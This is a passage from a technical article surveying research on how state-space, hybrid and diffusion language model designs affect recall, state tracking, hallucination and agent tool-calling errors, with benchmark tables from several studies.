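Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes its matrices from the current token. In simplified form, it derives a number Δ from the token, keeps a share exp(−Δ) of the old state and scales the new input by Δ. If Δ is 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its content and the token adds almost nothing, while a Δ of 3 keeps only 5% and lets the token replace the rest. This allows Mamba to skip filler words and store names, but it has to select what to store as it reads, often before it reaches the question.

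Older recurrent networks also carried a state, but they applied a nonlinear function at every step, so they had to process text one token at a time during training. The update above only multiplies and adds, so a computer can combine many steps in parallel, which makes training on large amounts of text practical. Restricting the update to these operations also limits what some of these models can compute.

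### What a fixed memory loses

In the 7-billion-parameter models in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a full attention layer needs 512 MiB to store about 32,000 tokens of context, while a recurrent layer needs about 1 MiB regardless of the text's length. With this fixed memory, the recurrent layer must lose some of the information in a long text, and *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves how much.

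In their setting, a model reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D and has to write it back. Everything it writes depends on its state at the end of the string. If the state can take |S| different values, the model can produce at most |S| different outputs, but there are Dᴸ possible strings. Its error rate is therefore at least

1 − |S| / Dᴸ.

A model fails at least half the time if its memory is one bit too small for the string, and at least 99.9% of the time if its memory is ten bits too small.

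Real states are big enough that this bound alone would rarely matter for a short document. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In practice the models fail much earlier, because they do not learn in training to store text perfectly. Jelassi and colleagues tested how well Pythia models, which are transformers, and Mamba models of similar size could copy passages of web text. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. When the words were in random order, which makes a text harder to compress, the largest Mamba did not copy any 300-token string correctly.

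Looking up a single detail is an easier version of the same task. Jelassi and colleagues gave the models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia again beat the largest Mamba. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and Pythia models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba fell behind as the paragraphs grew longer. These Mamba models predicted ordinary text slightly better than their Pythia counterparts, so the weakness did not show up in the usual measure of training success.

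Transformers also make copying errors. They appear to copy by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and writing whatever came next. Jelassi and colleagues confirmed this by planting duplicates in the strings, and accuracy fell once the repeated sequences were five or more tokens long. A transformer copying a contract with two nearly identical clauses could therefore easily jump from one to the other, while a state-space model is more likely to lose a detail that occurs only once, much earlier in the text.

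The order of the prompt also matters. When a small state-space model received the search key before the text, it could check for a match as it processed the text, and it made no errors on texts much longer than those in its training. Users of such models would therefore benefit from putting the question before the document.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured how much this weakness matters in ordinary text. They trained 17 language models of five designs and picked out the tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text, such as the surname when a person's full name comes up again. These made up only 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between attention and the alternatives. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. The gap was widest for pairs that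 were rare in the training data, and a lawyer or doctor would want a model to get a rare name in a long file right. The study covered H3, Hyena and RWKV, but not Mamba.

### Following swapped objects

State tracking is the task of working out how things stand after a series of changes. Suppose a ball is under the third of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 2. The ball moves to position 1, stays there, and ends in position 2. If the swaps happen in reverse order, the ball ends in position 5. Following variables through a program or pieces through a chess game can require the same kind of work.

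Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4 and Mamba, despite having a running memory that seems suited to tracking swapped objects, have much the same limit as transformers. All three can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a wide enough circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Tracking arbitrary swaps of five objects is outside this class if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as is widely conjectured.

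The reason is easiest to see in Mamba, whose matrices Aₜ are diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied separately. Numbers give the same product in any order, but the result of a series of swaps depends on their order. Stacking more layers helps, but only up to a certain length of text.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained models to combine long series of permutations and recorded how many layers each design needed for more than 90% accuracy. A traditional recurrent network and a modified S4, whose non-diagonal matrix Aₜ depended on the current token, each needed one layer at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the series grew. S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer and never needed more, so they may still make fewer tracking errors on short inputs.

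DeltaNet, a later recurrent design, gets past the limit with a small change. Its update matrix is

Aₜ = I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ,

where I leaves the state as it was, kₜ is a vector of length 1 computed from the token, and βₜ lies between 0 and 1. Take a state with two entries, a and b, and let k = (1, −1)/√2. With β at its maximum of 1, the update replaces both entries with their average, and the model can no longer tell which was which. If the matrix is I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ instead, the same token turns (a, b) into (b, a), which is exactly a swap.

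Doubling the term allows the matrix to have negative eigenvalues, so it can reverse the sign of some directions in the state. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that a finite-precision model of this kind whose eigenvalues are all real and non-negative cannot track whether a light switch is on or off through arbitrarily many flips. With a factor of −1, the model can simply set h to 1 − h at each flip. They trained simple recurrent models on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them on sequences of up to 256. Allowing negative values raised the models' scores from chance level to perfect.

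Merrill, Li and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), then used short pieces of code to test a transformer, a recurrent model built on Gated DeltaNet, and a hybrid of the two. Gated DeltaNet extends DeltaNet with a factor that lets old content fade. The models had to follow variables through a series of swaps, look up one entry in a long list of bits, or combine both tasks by tracking a pointer and then reading the bit it pointed to.

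| Task | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following swaps | Falls quickly with length | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Looking up a bit | Near-perfect | 83% with 64 bits, 68% with 128 | Perfect |
| Both together | Falls with length | Falls with length | Near-perfect |

Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model scored 22% on 128 swaps, compared with 20% for guessing among five values. The hybrid scored 36%. On the combined task, the hybrid fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet Merrill, Li and colleagues note that three prominent hybrids, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet or a close relative without negative eigenvalues. Nvidia's hybrids use Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba. Having recurrent layers does not guarantee that a model tracks state well.

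The theoretical limit also concerns answers that a model gives without writing out intermediate steps. A transformer that writes down the ball's position after each swap turns one long problem into many short ones, and its risk of error then depends on the error rate per step. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that *Olmo Hybrid* does not cover this case, and studies how much intermediate writing the designs need. Its lower bounds for transformers do not rest on an unproven conjecture, but its result for hybrids assumes a restricted form of attention. Current models usually write out their reasoning, so in practice better state tracking may shorten that reasoning rather than let them solve problems they previously could not.

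### When the text contains a falsehood

Sadi and colleagues tested how replacing attention affects factual errors by comparing five pairs of Pythia and Mamba models trained on the same text, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They first asked the largest pair 200 SimpleQA questions with no supporting text. Each model answered 3 correctly. Pythia gave no usable answer to 10 and Mamba to 2, which leaves 187 factual errors for Pythia and 195 for Mamba. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.096).

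Both models made factual errors on 182 of the same questions. Two independent systems with these error rates would also share about 182 errors (187 × 195/200). The questions were too hard for both models, so the overlap doesn't show whether they tend to fail together. For the same reason, the test could have missed a small effect of attention on factual recall.

The second part of the study found a clear difference. Sadi and colleagues collected 111 simple facts: 56 capitals, 16 currencies, 15 authors, 12 chemical symbols, 9 painters and 3 facts about planets. They placed a false version of each, such as Sydney as the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements. Each text had 9 or 31 lines, with the false line first, in the middle or last, which made 666 trials per model. The table shows the share of trials in which each model repeated the falsehood.

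| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia, 9 lines | Pythia, 31 lines | Mamba, 9 lines | Mamba, 31 lines | Mamba gave the true answer, 31 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 55.3% | 38.4% | 44.4% | 36.9% | 8.7% |
| 410M / 370M | 99.4% | 94.6% | 77.5% | 50.8% | 20.1% |
| 1B / 790M | 98.8% | 97.3% | 91.9% | 70.9% | 21.0% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 98.2% | 96.4% | 26.4% | 29.4% | 67.6% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 99.7% | 95.5% | 93.7% | 76.3% | 21.6% |

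The smallest models often could not read the planted line, so only the other four pairs are informative. In each of these, Mamba repeated the falsehood less often than Pythia. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia alone repeated it in 90 trials and Mamba alone in 6, counting both text lengths. Four other transformers, from the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families, repeated it in at least 98.8% of the 31-line trials.

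Mamba repeated fewer falsehoods than Pythia even when Sadi and colleagues counted only facts that both models could recall without any text. On those facts, Pythia repeated 264 of 279 falsehoods in the 31-line texts and Mamba repeated 210. The restriction matters because the gap could otherwise reflect Mamba's better recall: without any text, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba answered 103 of the 111 questions and its Pythia counterpart answered 95.

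It is harder to rule out that Mamba read the text less well. One check used true statements about facts that a model had not known, so that it could find the answer only in the text. With 31 lines of text, Mamba found the answer in 7 of 8 cases at 2.8 billion parameters and 14 of 14 at 790 million, but in only 43 of 57 at 370 million, where Pythia found it in 68 of 70. A model may also read a line less well when it has a different answer stored than when it has none. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba repeated the falsehood least often when the falsehood was in the middle of the text (63%, against 79% at the start and 87% at the end), and less often in longer texts. A memory that loses details would be expected to produce both patterns. However, text length made little difference to the 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose unusual resistance to the falsehood may be an accident of a single training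 run.

Strong associations also made Mamba less likely to repeat falsehoods. Across the four informative pairs, it repeated 35% of falsehoods about authors and 37% of those about chemical symbols, but 67% of those about capitals and planets.

### Whether resisting the text is an advantage

The prompt in this study told the models to answer using only the text. By that standard, repeating the falsehood was the right response, and Mamba failed to follow the instruction when it gave true answers. Under the definition of hallucination used here, each response is wrong in one sense, because "Sydney" is false and "Canberra" is not supported by the text the model was given.

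Which of these errors is worse depends on how often the document is right. Suppose that a document and a model's memory conflict, that one of them is correct, and that the model follows the document equally often whether the document is right or wrong. Using the 31-line figures for the largest pair, if the document is wrong in 10% of such conflicts, Pythia would answer wrongly in about 14% of them and Mamba in about 29%. Mamba would have the lower error rate only if the document were wrong in more than about half of the conflicts.

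This assumption may be unfair to Mamba, since the study did not measure how often it rejects a true statement that contradicts a firm but mistaken memory. But people usually give a model documents because they expect them to be more current or more specific than its training data. Mamba's tendency would probably do more harm than good in a system that answers from a hospital's own records, but it could help one that reads web pages anyone can edit. Neither design checks whether the text is true, and Sadi and colleagues point out that resistance is a disadvantage when the context is the better source. All the models in this part of the study were base models of at most 3 billion parameters, not trained to follow instructions, so the rates may be quite different in a current assistant.

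### An earlier comparison across many tasks

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared attention-only, recurrent and hybrid models on 20 tasks that test for hallucination. The models ranged from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Neither the attention-only models nor the alternatives hallucinated more overall, but they differed on individual tasks.

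On PopQA, which asks about little-known subjects, recurrent and hybrid models did much worse than transformers. FalconMamba, a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model, scored 0.7 out of 100, against 17.5 for the transformer Falcon. Jamba, a hybrid, scored 0.4, against 31.9 for Mixtral, a transformer of similar size. Scores this close to zero are suspicious, especially since FalconMamba outscored Falcon, 39.9 to 33.0, on the full group of question-answering tasks that includes PopQA. The format of FalconMamba's answers may have hurt it on PopQA more than missing knowledge did.

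The order was reversed on MemoTrap, where a model has to give a well-known proverb an unusual ending. FalconMamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9. Huang and colleagues concluded that recurrent models may rely more on the context and less on what they have memorised. Sadi and colleagues found the opposite with Pythia and Mamba. The tasks differ, since MemoTrap puts a short instruction right before the answer, while the planted falsehoods were often many lines back. A recurrent state that favours recent text could produce both results. The models also differ. The early Mamba and Pythia models had much less training and did not show the pattern that Huang and colleagues saw in the others.

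Most of these studies compare models from different developers, so training data could explain much of the result. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with Llama 3 8B, a transformer. They replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with Mamba layers and trained the new layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to random values and retrained them. They then trained all four versions to follow instructions. Faithfulness is the average score on tasks that require sticking to the given text or instruction, and factuality is the average score on tasks that require true statements.

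| Layers retrained | Faithfulness before instruction training | Faithfulness after | Factuality before | Factuality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, as attention | 31.4 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| 25%, as Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| 50%, as attention | 30.3 | 34.8 | 39.0 | 40.6 |
| 50%, as Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.6 |

Before instruction training, the versions with Mamba layers were about four points more faithful than the attention versions and equally factual. After it, the faithfulness advantage was gone, because the attention versions improved and the Mamba versions hardly changed. Huang and colleagues stress that recurrent layers make a model faithful without extra training. But the assistants people use have all had instruction training, and this experiment suggests that the choice of layer makes little difference for them.

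### Hybrid models

Because attention is good at recall and some recurrent layers are good at state tracking, several developers now combine them. According to Merrill, Li and colleagues, attention makes up 8% of the layers in Nvidia's Nemotron-H, 15% in its later Nemotron 3 Nano, and 25% in both Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Ai2's own Olmo Hybrid. Even a small share of attention restores much of the recall. The next table gives scores out of 100 on RULER, a set of tests that require a model to find and combine information in long texts.

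| Model | Attention layers | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba 7B | none | 68.2 | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 15% | 96.2 | 90.3 |
| Kimi Linear | 25% | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 25% | 92.7 | 86.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | all | 94.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | all | 95.5 | 90.1 |

These models differ in size and training data. Qwen 3 8B, which uses only attention, does as well on long texts as the best hybrids. Only Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 come close to a matched comparison. They have 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters, and Ai2 trained them on largely the same data, though it changed some settings in the later stages of training. Merrill, Li and colleagues did this work partly because no controlled comparison with a modern hybrid existed at this scale.

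When Ai2 adapted both Olmo models to long texts by the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens (23% errors) and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 (29% errors). At 4,000 tokens the hybrid made more errors than Olmo 3, 7% against 4%. Merrill, Li and colleagues expected a second adaptation method to suit the hybrid. It raised the hybrid's score at 64,000 tokens to 85.0, but they did not report a score for Olmo 3 with that method.

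The comparison also favors the hybrid more than it appears to. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the attention layers cover only the latest 4,096 tokens, and Ai2 replaced these layers. The result shows that recurrent layers can beat short-window attention on long texts, but not that they beat full attention.

The hybrid made somewhat fewer errors on general knowledge. At the end of base training, it missed 30.0% of multiple-choice questions in science and technical subjects, compared with 33.8% for Olmo 3. After the first stage of assistant training, the hybrid scored 25.1 on PopQA and Olmo 3 scored 20.8, but after the later stages they were within half a point of each other. These PopQA results don't support the idea that recurrent layers make a model forget rare facts.

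By the last stage of assistant training, the hybrid also scored lower than Olmo 3 on some tests. It scored 10.2 on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.4 for Olmo 3. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it scored 57.3, compared with 69.3. Merrill, Li and colleagues had reused training data designed for the transformer, and they expect better results from data made for the hybrid. They may be right, but these results show that the rest of the training can easily outweigh a change of architecture.

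Ai2 thus reports fewer errors on several benchmarks, but the main advantage it claims is efficiency. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% less training text. None of the improvements comes close to the factor of ten that separates one safety integrity level from the next. The benchmarks count right answers, so they do not show how often the model guessed when it could have abstained. Merrill, Li and colleagues left safety tests to future work.

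They did find a type of error that matters less in transformers. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply under some software settings that speed up text generation. They suspect these settings introduce tiny rounding differences, which build up as the model updates its state thousands of times. An attention layer goes back to the stored tokens at each step, so it has no running state in which such differences can accumulate. Storing the state with 32 bits per number restored similar scores, which supports this explanation. Turning off the optimisation also restored them, but text generation then ran at only about 50% to 90% of Olmo 3's speed. The same trained hybrid can therefore have different error rates on two servers, and a test on one is weak evidence about the other unless their numerical settings match.

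## Diffusion language models: writing many positions at once and revising them

State-space and hybrid models still write from left to right, while diffusion language models fill in a masked answer over several rounds. The LLaDA family and Dream are open models of this kind, and the company Inception sells a series called Mercury. Their main selling point is speed, since they can fill several positions per pass instead of one. Some researchers also expect them to make fewer errors.

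### How masked diffusion writes a sentence

Take the sentence "The flight landed in San Diego" and count each word as one token. During training, the developers' software blanks out a random share of the tokens, leaving for example "The □ landed □ San □". The network reads the whole line and predicts all the missing words at once. Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, gives the quantity to minimise as the average over training examples of

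−(1/|M|) Σ log P(xᵢ | z), summed over the masked positions i,

where z is the partly masked text, xᵢ the original token at position i, and |M| the number of masked positions. The share of blanks varies between examples, so the network learns to fill both nearly complete and nearly empty texts. Like next-token training, this rewards agreement with the training text, so Kalai and colleagues' argument about missing facts should apply here too.

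Suppose a user asks where the flight landed, and the model gives New York a 40% chance, San Francisco 35% and San Diego 25%. The network starts with six blanks and computes probabilities for all of them at once. The software keeps only predictions above a threshold, say 70%. In the first round, "The", "flight", "landed" and "in" clear it. The best candidate for the fifth position is "San", at 60%, and for the sixth it is "York", at 40%. Both are still below the threshold in the second round, so the software fills in the more probable one, "San". With "San" in place, the network rules out "York" and predicts "Francisco" in the third round, which completes the sentence in three rounds instead of the six needed to write one word at a time.

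If the software had filled all six positions in the first round, it would have written "San York", a name to which the model gives no probability. The model cannot base its choice for one position on its choice for another in the same round. Autoregressive generation avoids this error because it chooses the second word of a name based on the first. A higher threshold makes the error rarer in diffusion models but slows them down.

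Many recent systems combine the two orders. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) describes how LLaDA2.1 divides its answer into blocks, typically of 32 tokens, and writes the blocks from left to right. The model's prediction for each position can use every other position in the same block and all earlier text, but not later blocks. Once a block is finished, the software freezes it.

### What the design promises

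*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) sets out the theoretical case that diffusion language models should hallucinate less. A network that sees the whole answer can make the beginning fit the end, and it could in principle repair an early error before later text builds on it. Such repairs would remove one premise of the argument that errors compound, which is that mistakes are permanent.

Diffusion might also help with the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Berglund and colleagues described it in 2024. Suppose a model has read only the sentence "Mira Olsen composed *Northern Lights*". It may complete that sentence correctly but still be unable to name the composer of *Northern Lights*, because next-token training only has it predict the title from the name. Masked training sometimes hides the name and leaves the title visible, so the model is also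 trained to predict the name from the title.

Writing in blocks weakens the first two promises. A model that writes in blocks of 32 positions can use at most 31 later positions when filling one in, and it cannot change a finished block. Guo and Tan say that current diffusion models do not fully escape the reversal curse, but they do not test the same fact in both directions.

### Why a filled position stays filled

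The simplest diffusion models cannot revise at all. Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, give the rule that governs each round. Let α be the share of positions that are visible. When a round moves the text from a share α₁ to a larger share α₂, a masked position receives a token with probability

(α₂ − α₁) / (1 − α₁),

and otherwise stays masked. Going from half visible to three quarters visible, for example, each blank has a 50% chance of being filled. A position that already holds a token keeps it with probability 1.

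This follows from how the models are trained. Masking replaces tokens with blanks but never with other tokens, so every visible token in a training example is correct, and the network has no wrong tokens to learn from. The loss also counts only masked positions, so the network's output at visible positions is untrained. To test this, Schiff and colleagues added correction passes to an ordinary fine-tuned diffusion model, which failed to correct its errors.

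"San York" would therefore stay in the text, and later rounds would build on it. A conventional model cannot delete its mistakes either, but it predicts each token from all the earlier ones. Plain masked diffusion predicts the tokens filled in the same round independently of one another, and it still cannot revise them afterwards.

### Hallucination in two pairs of models

Guo and Tan compared the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with the conventional models LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, respectively. LLaDA and LLaMA have similar networks and sizes but were trained differently. Dream and Qwen are more closely matched, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's trained weights and converted the model to diffusion. All four were base models, without assistant training. The diffusion models used as many rounds as there were tokens to write, which is their slowest and most careful setting.

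The tests came from HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark. They consisted of 5,000 short questions about Wikipedia pages, 250 requests for longer answers, and questions about 2,000 invented names of species and medicines. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
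|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: wrong, as a share of those answered | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Short questions: correct, as a share of all | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Short questions: declined | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Long answers: claims supported by the source | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse in both pairs. LLaDA's larger deficit could come from its training data. Dream's deficit is harder to explain that way, but converting Qwen to diffusion required further training, which may have damaged some of Qwen's knowledge.

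Across all 5,000 questions, Dream gave a wrong answer to about 67% and Qwen to about 73%. Dream made fewer false statements because it declined more often, which the rates among answered questions don't show. But it didn't decline the right questions, since withholding doubtful answers should make a model more accurate on the rest, and Dream was less accurate than Qwen on the questions it answered.

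Guo and Tan also varied the number of rounds on the long answers, from 128 to 1,024. LLaDA's combined score for accuracy and coverage stayed at about 0.27, while Dream's rose steadily. Guo and Tan attribute the difference to the order of filling, since LLaDA in practice works mostly from left to right while Dream jumps around the text. They describe Dream's improvement as refinement, though neither model can change a filled position. On a text of 1,024 tokens, the extra rounds reduce the number of tokens filled at once from eight to one, so fewer are chosen without taking the others into account. Even at one token per round, Dream scored 0.340, below Qwen's 0.387.

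### Three new kinds of breakdown

Some of the diffusion models' failures look unlike any of the conventional models' failures. Guo and Tan labelled 200 hallucinated outputs by hand, allowing more than one label for each.

| Type of failure | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete denoising | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion | 38% | 58% |
| Premature termination | 18% | 13% |

Incomplete denoising tends to occur when a question concerns a rare name. The model puts nonsense tokens late in the answer and fills the remaining positions with empty phrases that connect the question to the nonsense. In context intrusion, the model happens to place a common token, such as a number or a programming keyword, further along in the text. It then has to fill the earlier positions with text that leads up to that token, and the answer turns into a maths problem or a coding tutorial. Premature termination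 happens when parts of the text that the model filled separately do not fit together, and the model ends the answer abruptly or inserts a broken separator.

The percentages are shares of outputs already judged to be hallucinated, so they do not show how often these failures occur in ordinary use. Guo and Tan also caution that the models had not been trained to fill stretches as long as 1,024 tokens, which may have made their output worse than it would be in a real product.

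Some of these additional errors may be easier to catch than factual mistakes. A reader will notice when a description of a railway station turns into a programming lesson, but will probably not notice a wrong date in a fluent sentence. The study did not measure how often people or programs catch the additional errors.

### Repeated actions and malformed tool calls

The gap is much wider when the models act as agents. In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four diffusion models and two conventional ones on 336 tasks in simulated environments and 758 tool-calling problems from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The simulated tasks involved household chores, science experiments and moving around a grid.

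| Model | Simulated environments, average success | Tool calling, overall | Tool calling over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (conventional) | 45.0% | 57.8% | 12.5% |
| Ministral-8B (conventional) | 31.8% | 39.5% | 4.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 7.5% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Dream-7B | 3.4% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 3.1% | 15.0% | 0% |
| dLLM-Var 8B | 2.0% | 28.0% | 0% |

In the simulated environments, the diffusion models fell into retry loops far more often than the conventional models. Lu and colleagues counted a retry loop whenever a model took the same action at least three times in a row. In tool calling, three of the four diffusion models were especially prone to producing calls that broke the required JSON format. The fourth, LLaDA-8B, more often left out an argument or a value.

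Malformed calls fail visibly, but they were hard to repair. With three automatic format checks combined, only 21% of outputs became valid and only 14% were also correct. Malformed calls can also be mistaken for caution. Fast-dLLM v2 scored 99% on recognising when no tool was needed, because the scoring counted many of its faulty calls as decisions not to use a tool.

Lu and colleagues blame parallel filling, arguing that it makes each step depend less on earlier ones. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the conventional models are not matched to the diffusion models. Fast-dLLM v2, for instance, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but is compared with the later Qwen3-8B. With the same network, a different filling rule raised Fast-dLLM v2's success on household tasks from 3.3% to 10.4%. Some of the failures therefore come from how the software runs these models, though 10.4% is still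 far below Qwen3-8B's 76.1%.

The same diffusion models were useful in a smaller role, summarising an agent's earlier steps. Summarising does not require the model to commit to an action, and an awkward phrase in a summary does less harm than a missing bracket in a tool call. When Qwen3-8B acted as the agent but saw only its last few steps and a periodic summary of the earlier ones, it completed 34.9% of tasks with its own summaries and 40.5% with summaries by LLaDA-8B. With no summary it completed 28.4%. Ministral-8B, however, did slightly better with its own summaries than with LLaDA's.

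### Replacing or erasing doubtful tokens

Developers have responded by adding ways to change positions that are already filled. LLaDA2.1, from early 2026, introduced token editing. After each round of filling, the network recomputes probabilities for the visible positions in the block. If its top choice at a position differs from the current token and has a probability above a threshold (50% in the standard setting), the software replaces the token. To train the network for this, developers put random wrong tokens into some texts and have it restore the originals. On GSM8K, 1,319 school mathematics problems, Yao measured 86.6% accuracy for the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1-mini without editing and 89.5% with it.

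Editing leaves a wrong token in place if no replacement reaches a probability threshold, even when the model gives the token itself a very low probability. In an example from *Targeted Remasking*, the text reads "He felt very purple." The model gives "purple" a probability of 0.002%, but its best alternatives are "sad" at 12% and "happy" at 11%. Neither reaches the threshold, so "purple" stays. Editing can also happen too early. In a question whose answer was 857, the model had filled in only the 8 when it replaced that digit with a 6, at 64% confidence, and it gave 657 as its answer.

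Yao's alternative is to turn a doubtful token back into a blank and let later rounds fill it again. A blank has little effect on the words predicted around it, but a plausible wrong word pushes them towards a consistent but false sentence. In "I went to France and visited the □ Tower", LLaDA2.1-mini gives "Eiffel" a probability of 97%. With the country blanked out as well, "Eiffel" still gets 82%. If an earlier mistake has put "Japan" in place of "France", the model predicts "Tokyo", at 91%.

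The method in *Remask, Don't Replace* blanks any token whose current probability is below 70%, at most three times per position. Compared with token editing, it raised LLaDA2.1-mini's score on 15 of 17 benchmarks, and the other two fell by no more than 0.12 points. The average gain was about 0.9 points. The largest gain, 3.7 points on the programming test HumanEval+, is 6 of 164 problems, so chance could explain some of the individual gains. The method also raised the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1-flash's scores on all six benchmarks tried. It gave no clear benefit to Dream-7B or the base version of LLaDA-8B, which had no training in correction.

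These gains require two to three times as many passes through the network as token editing. On 7 of the 17 benchmarks, the model needed more than the one pass per token that ordinary autoregressive generation uses. Extra computation helps even when the tokens to revise are chosen at random. On GSM8K, blanking random tokens scored 91.3%, about the same as the 91.1% for blanking likely errors, but used five times as many passes. Targeting likely errors therefore mainly reduced the computation needed for revision on this test.

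The benefit also varied by type of error. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall with 17,944 questions, blanking doubtful tokens raised the score from 53.18% to 53.24%. This agrees with Sadi and colleagues' finding that correcting an early error in conventional models did not supply facts the model lacked. Returning to a position can fix a token that conflicts with the surrounding text, but a false date that the model has learned as fact does not conflict with the rest of the sentence.

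Some of the errors that revision fixes may come from the software that runs the model. In *Targeted Remasking*, LLaDA2.1-mini with token editing made 194 errors on the 1,098 problems of CMATH, a Chinese school mathematics test. In 155 of them, the model's working contained the right answer but its final line garbled it, for example by turning 18 into 188 or 32 into 2. Blanking doubtful tokens reduced the errors to 129 and raised accuracy from 82.3% to 88.3%. When Yao later ran the same model with different serving software and a different test procedure, token editing alone scored 92.3% and blanking added only 0.09 points. Most of the garbling had evidently disappeared before blanking was applied.

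### Training on the model's own mistakes

Random wrong tokens are poor training data for a model that must correct its own, more plausible errors. "Banana" in place of "France" is easy to spot, but during generation the model has to spot "Japan". Schiff and colleagues therefore train the network on its own errors. The network first fills in a masked text, taking its top choice at every position. It then reads this draft and learns to restore the original text at every position, including those that were not masked. During generation, the model alternates between filling in masked positions and correcting the draft.

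Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B with and without training on its own mistakes, using the same data. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the plain version solved 58.5% and the version trained on its own mistakes solved 72.6%. With correction passes switched off, the latter still solved 69.5%, so most of the gain did not come from revising answers. They suggest that training on flawed drafts makes the network less sensitive to errors in its own earlier tokens, or that the additional task simply improves training. Each step of this training requires an extra pass, but training the plain version for twice as many steps did not close the gap.

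In a smaller experiment, *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) applied the idea to LLaDA2.1's editor by briefly training LLaDA2.1-mini further, mostly on its own errors. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 87.8% on CMATH, by 1.6 points on a test of physical common sense and by 0.9 points on TriviaQA, but stayed at 9 of 30 on a mathematics competition. The CMATH baseline is the same low figure as in *Targeted Remasking*, and most of the gain again came from final numbers that the model had worked out correctly and then garbled. Some of the original model's edits had been harmful, and the retrained model made fewer edits overall, 1.7 per 100 tokens on CMATH instead of 4.3.

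On GSM8K, where several of these repairs can be compared, each removed between 15% and 30% of the remaining errors.

| Change | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding token editing | LLaDA2.1-mini, 16B | 86.6% | 89.5% | 22% |
| Blanking instead of editing | LLaDA2.1-mini, 16B | 89.6% | 91.2% | 15% |
| Blanking instead of editing | LLaDA2.1-flash, 100B | 92.9% | 94.3% | 20% |
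| Training on own mistakes, with correction passes | LLaDA-8B, fine-tuned | 88.9% | 92.2% | 30% |

These improvements are useful but fall well short of a tenfold reduction in errors. The studies also compare diffusion models with other diffusion models. Guo and Tan left testing of the newer repairs to future work, so their results do not show whether a repaired model would still hallucinate more than a comparable conventional model.

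### Inserting and deleting

None of these methods shifts tokens to make room for a missing word, so the model has to replace the tokens that follow it. To turn "The flight landed San Diego □" into "The flight landed in San Diego", it has to change "San" to "in", "Diego" to "San" and the blank to "Diego". In a longer block, one omission can require dozens of replacements.

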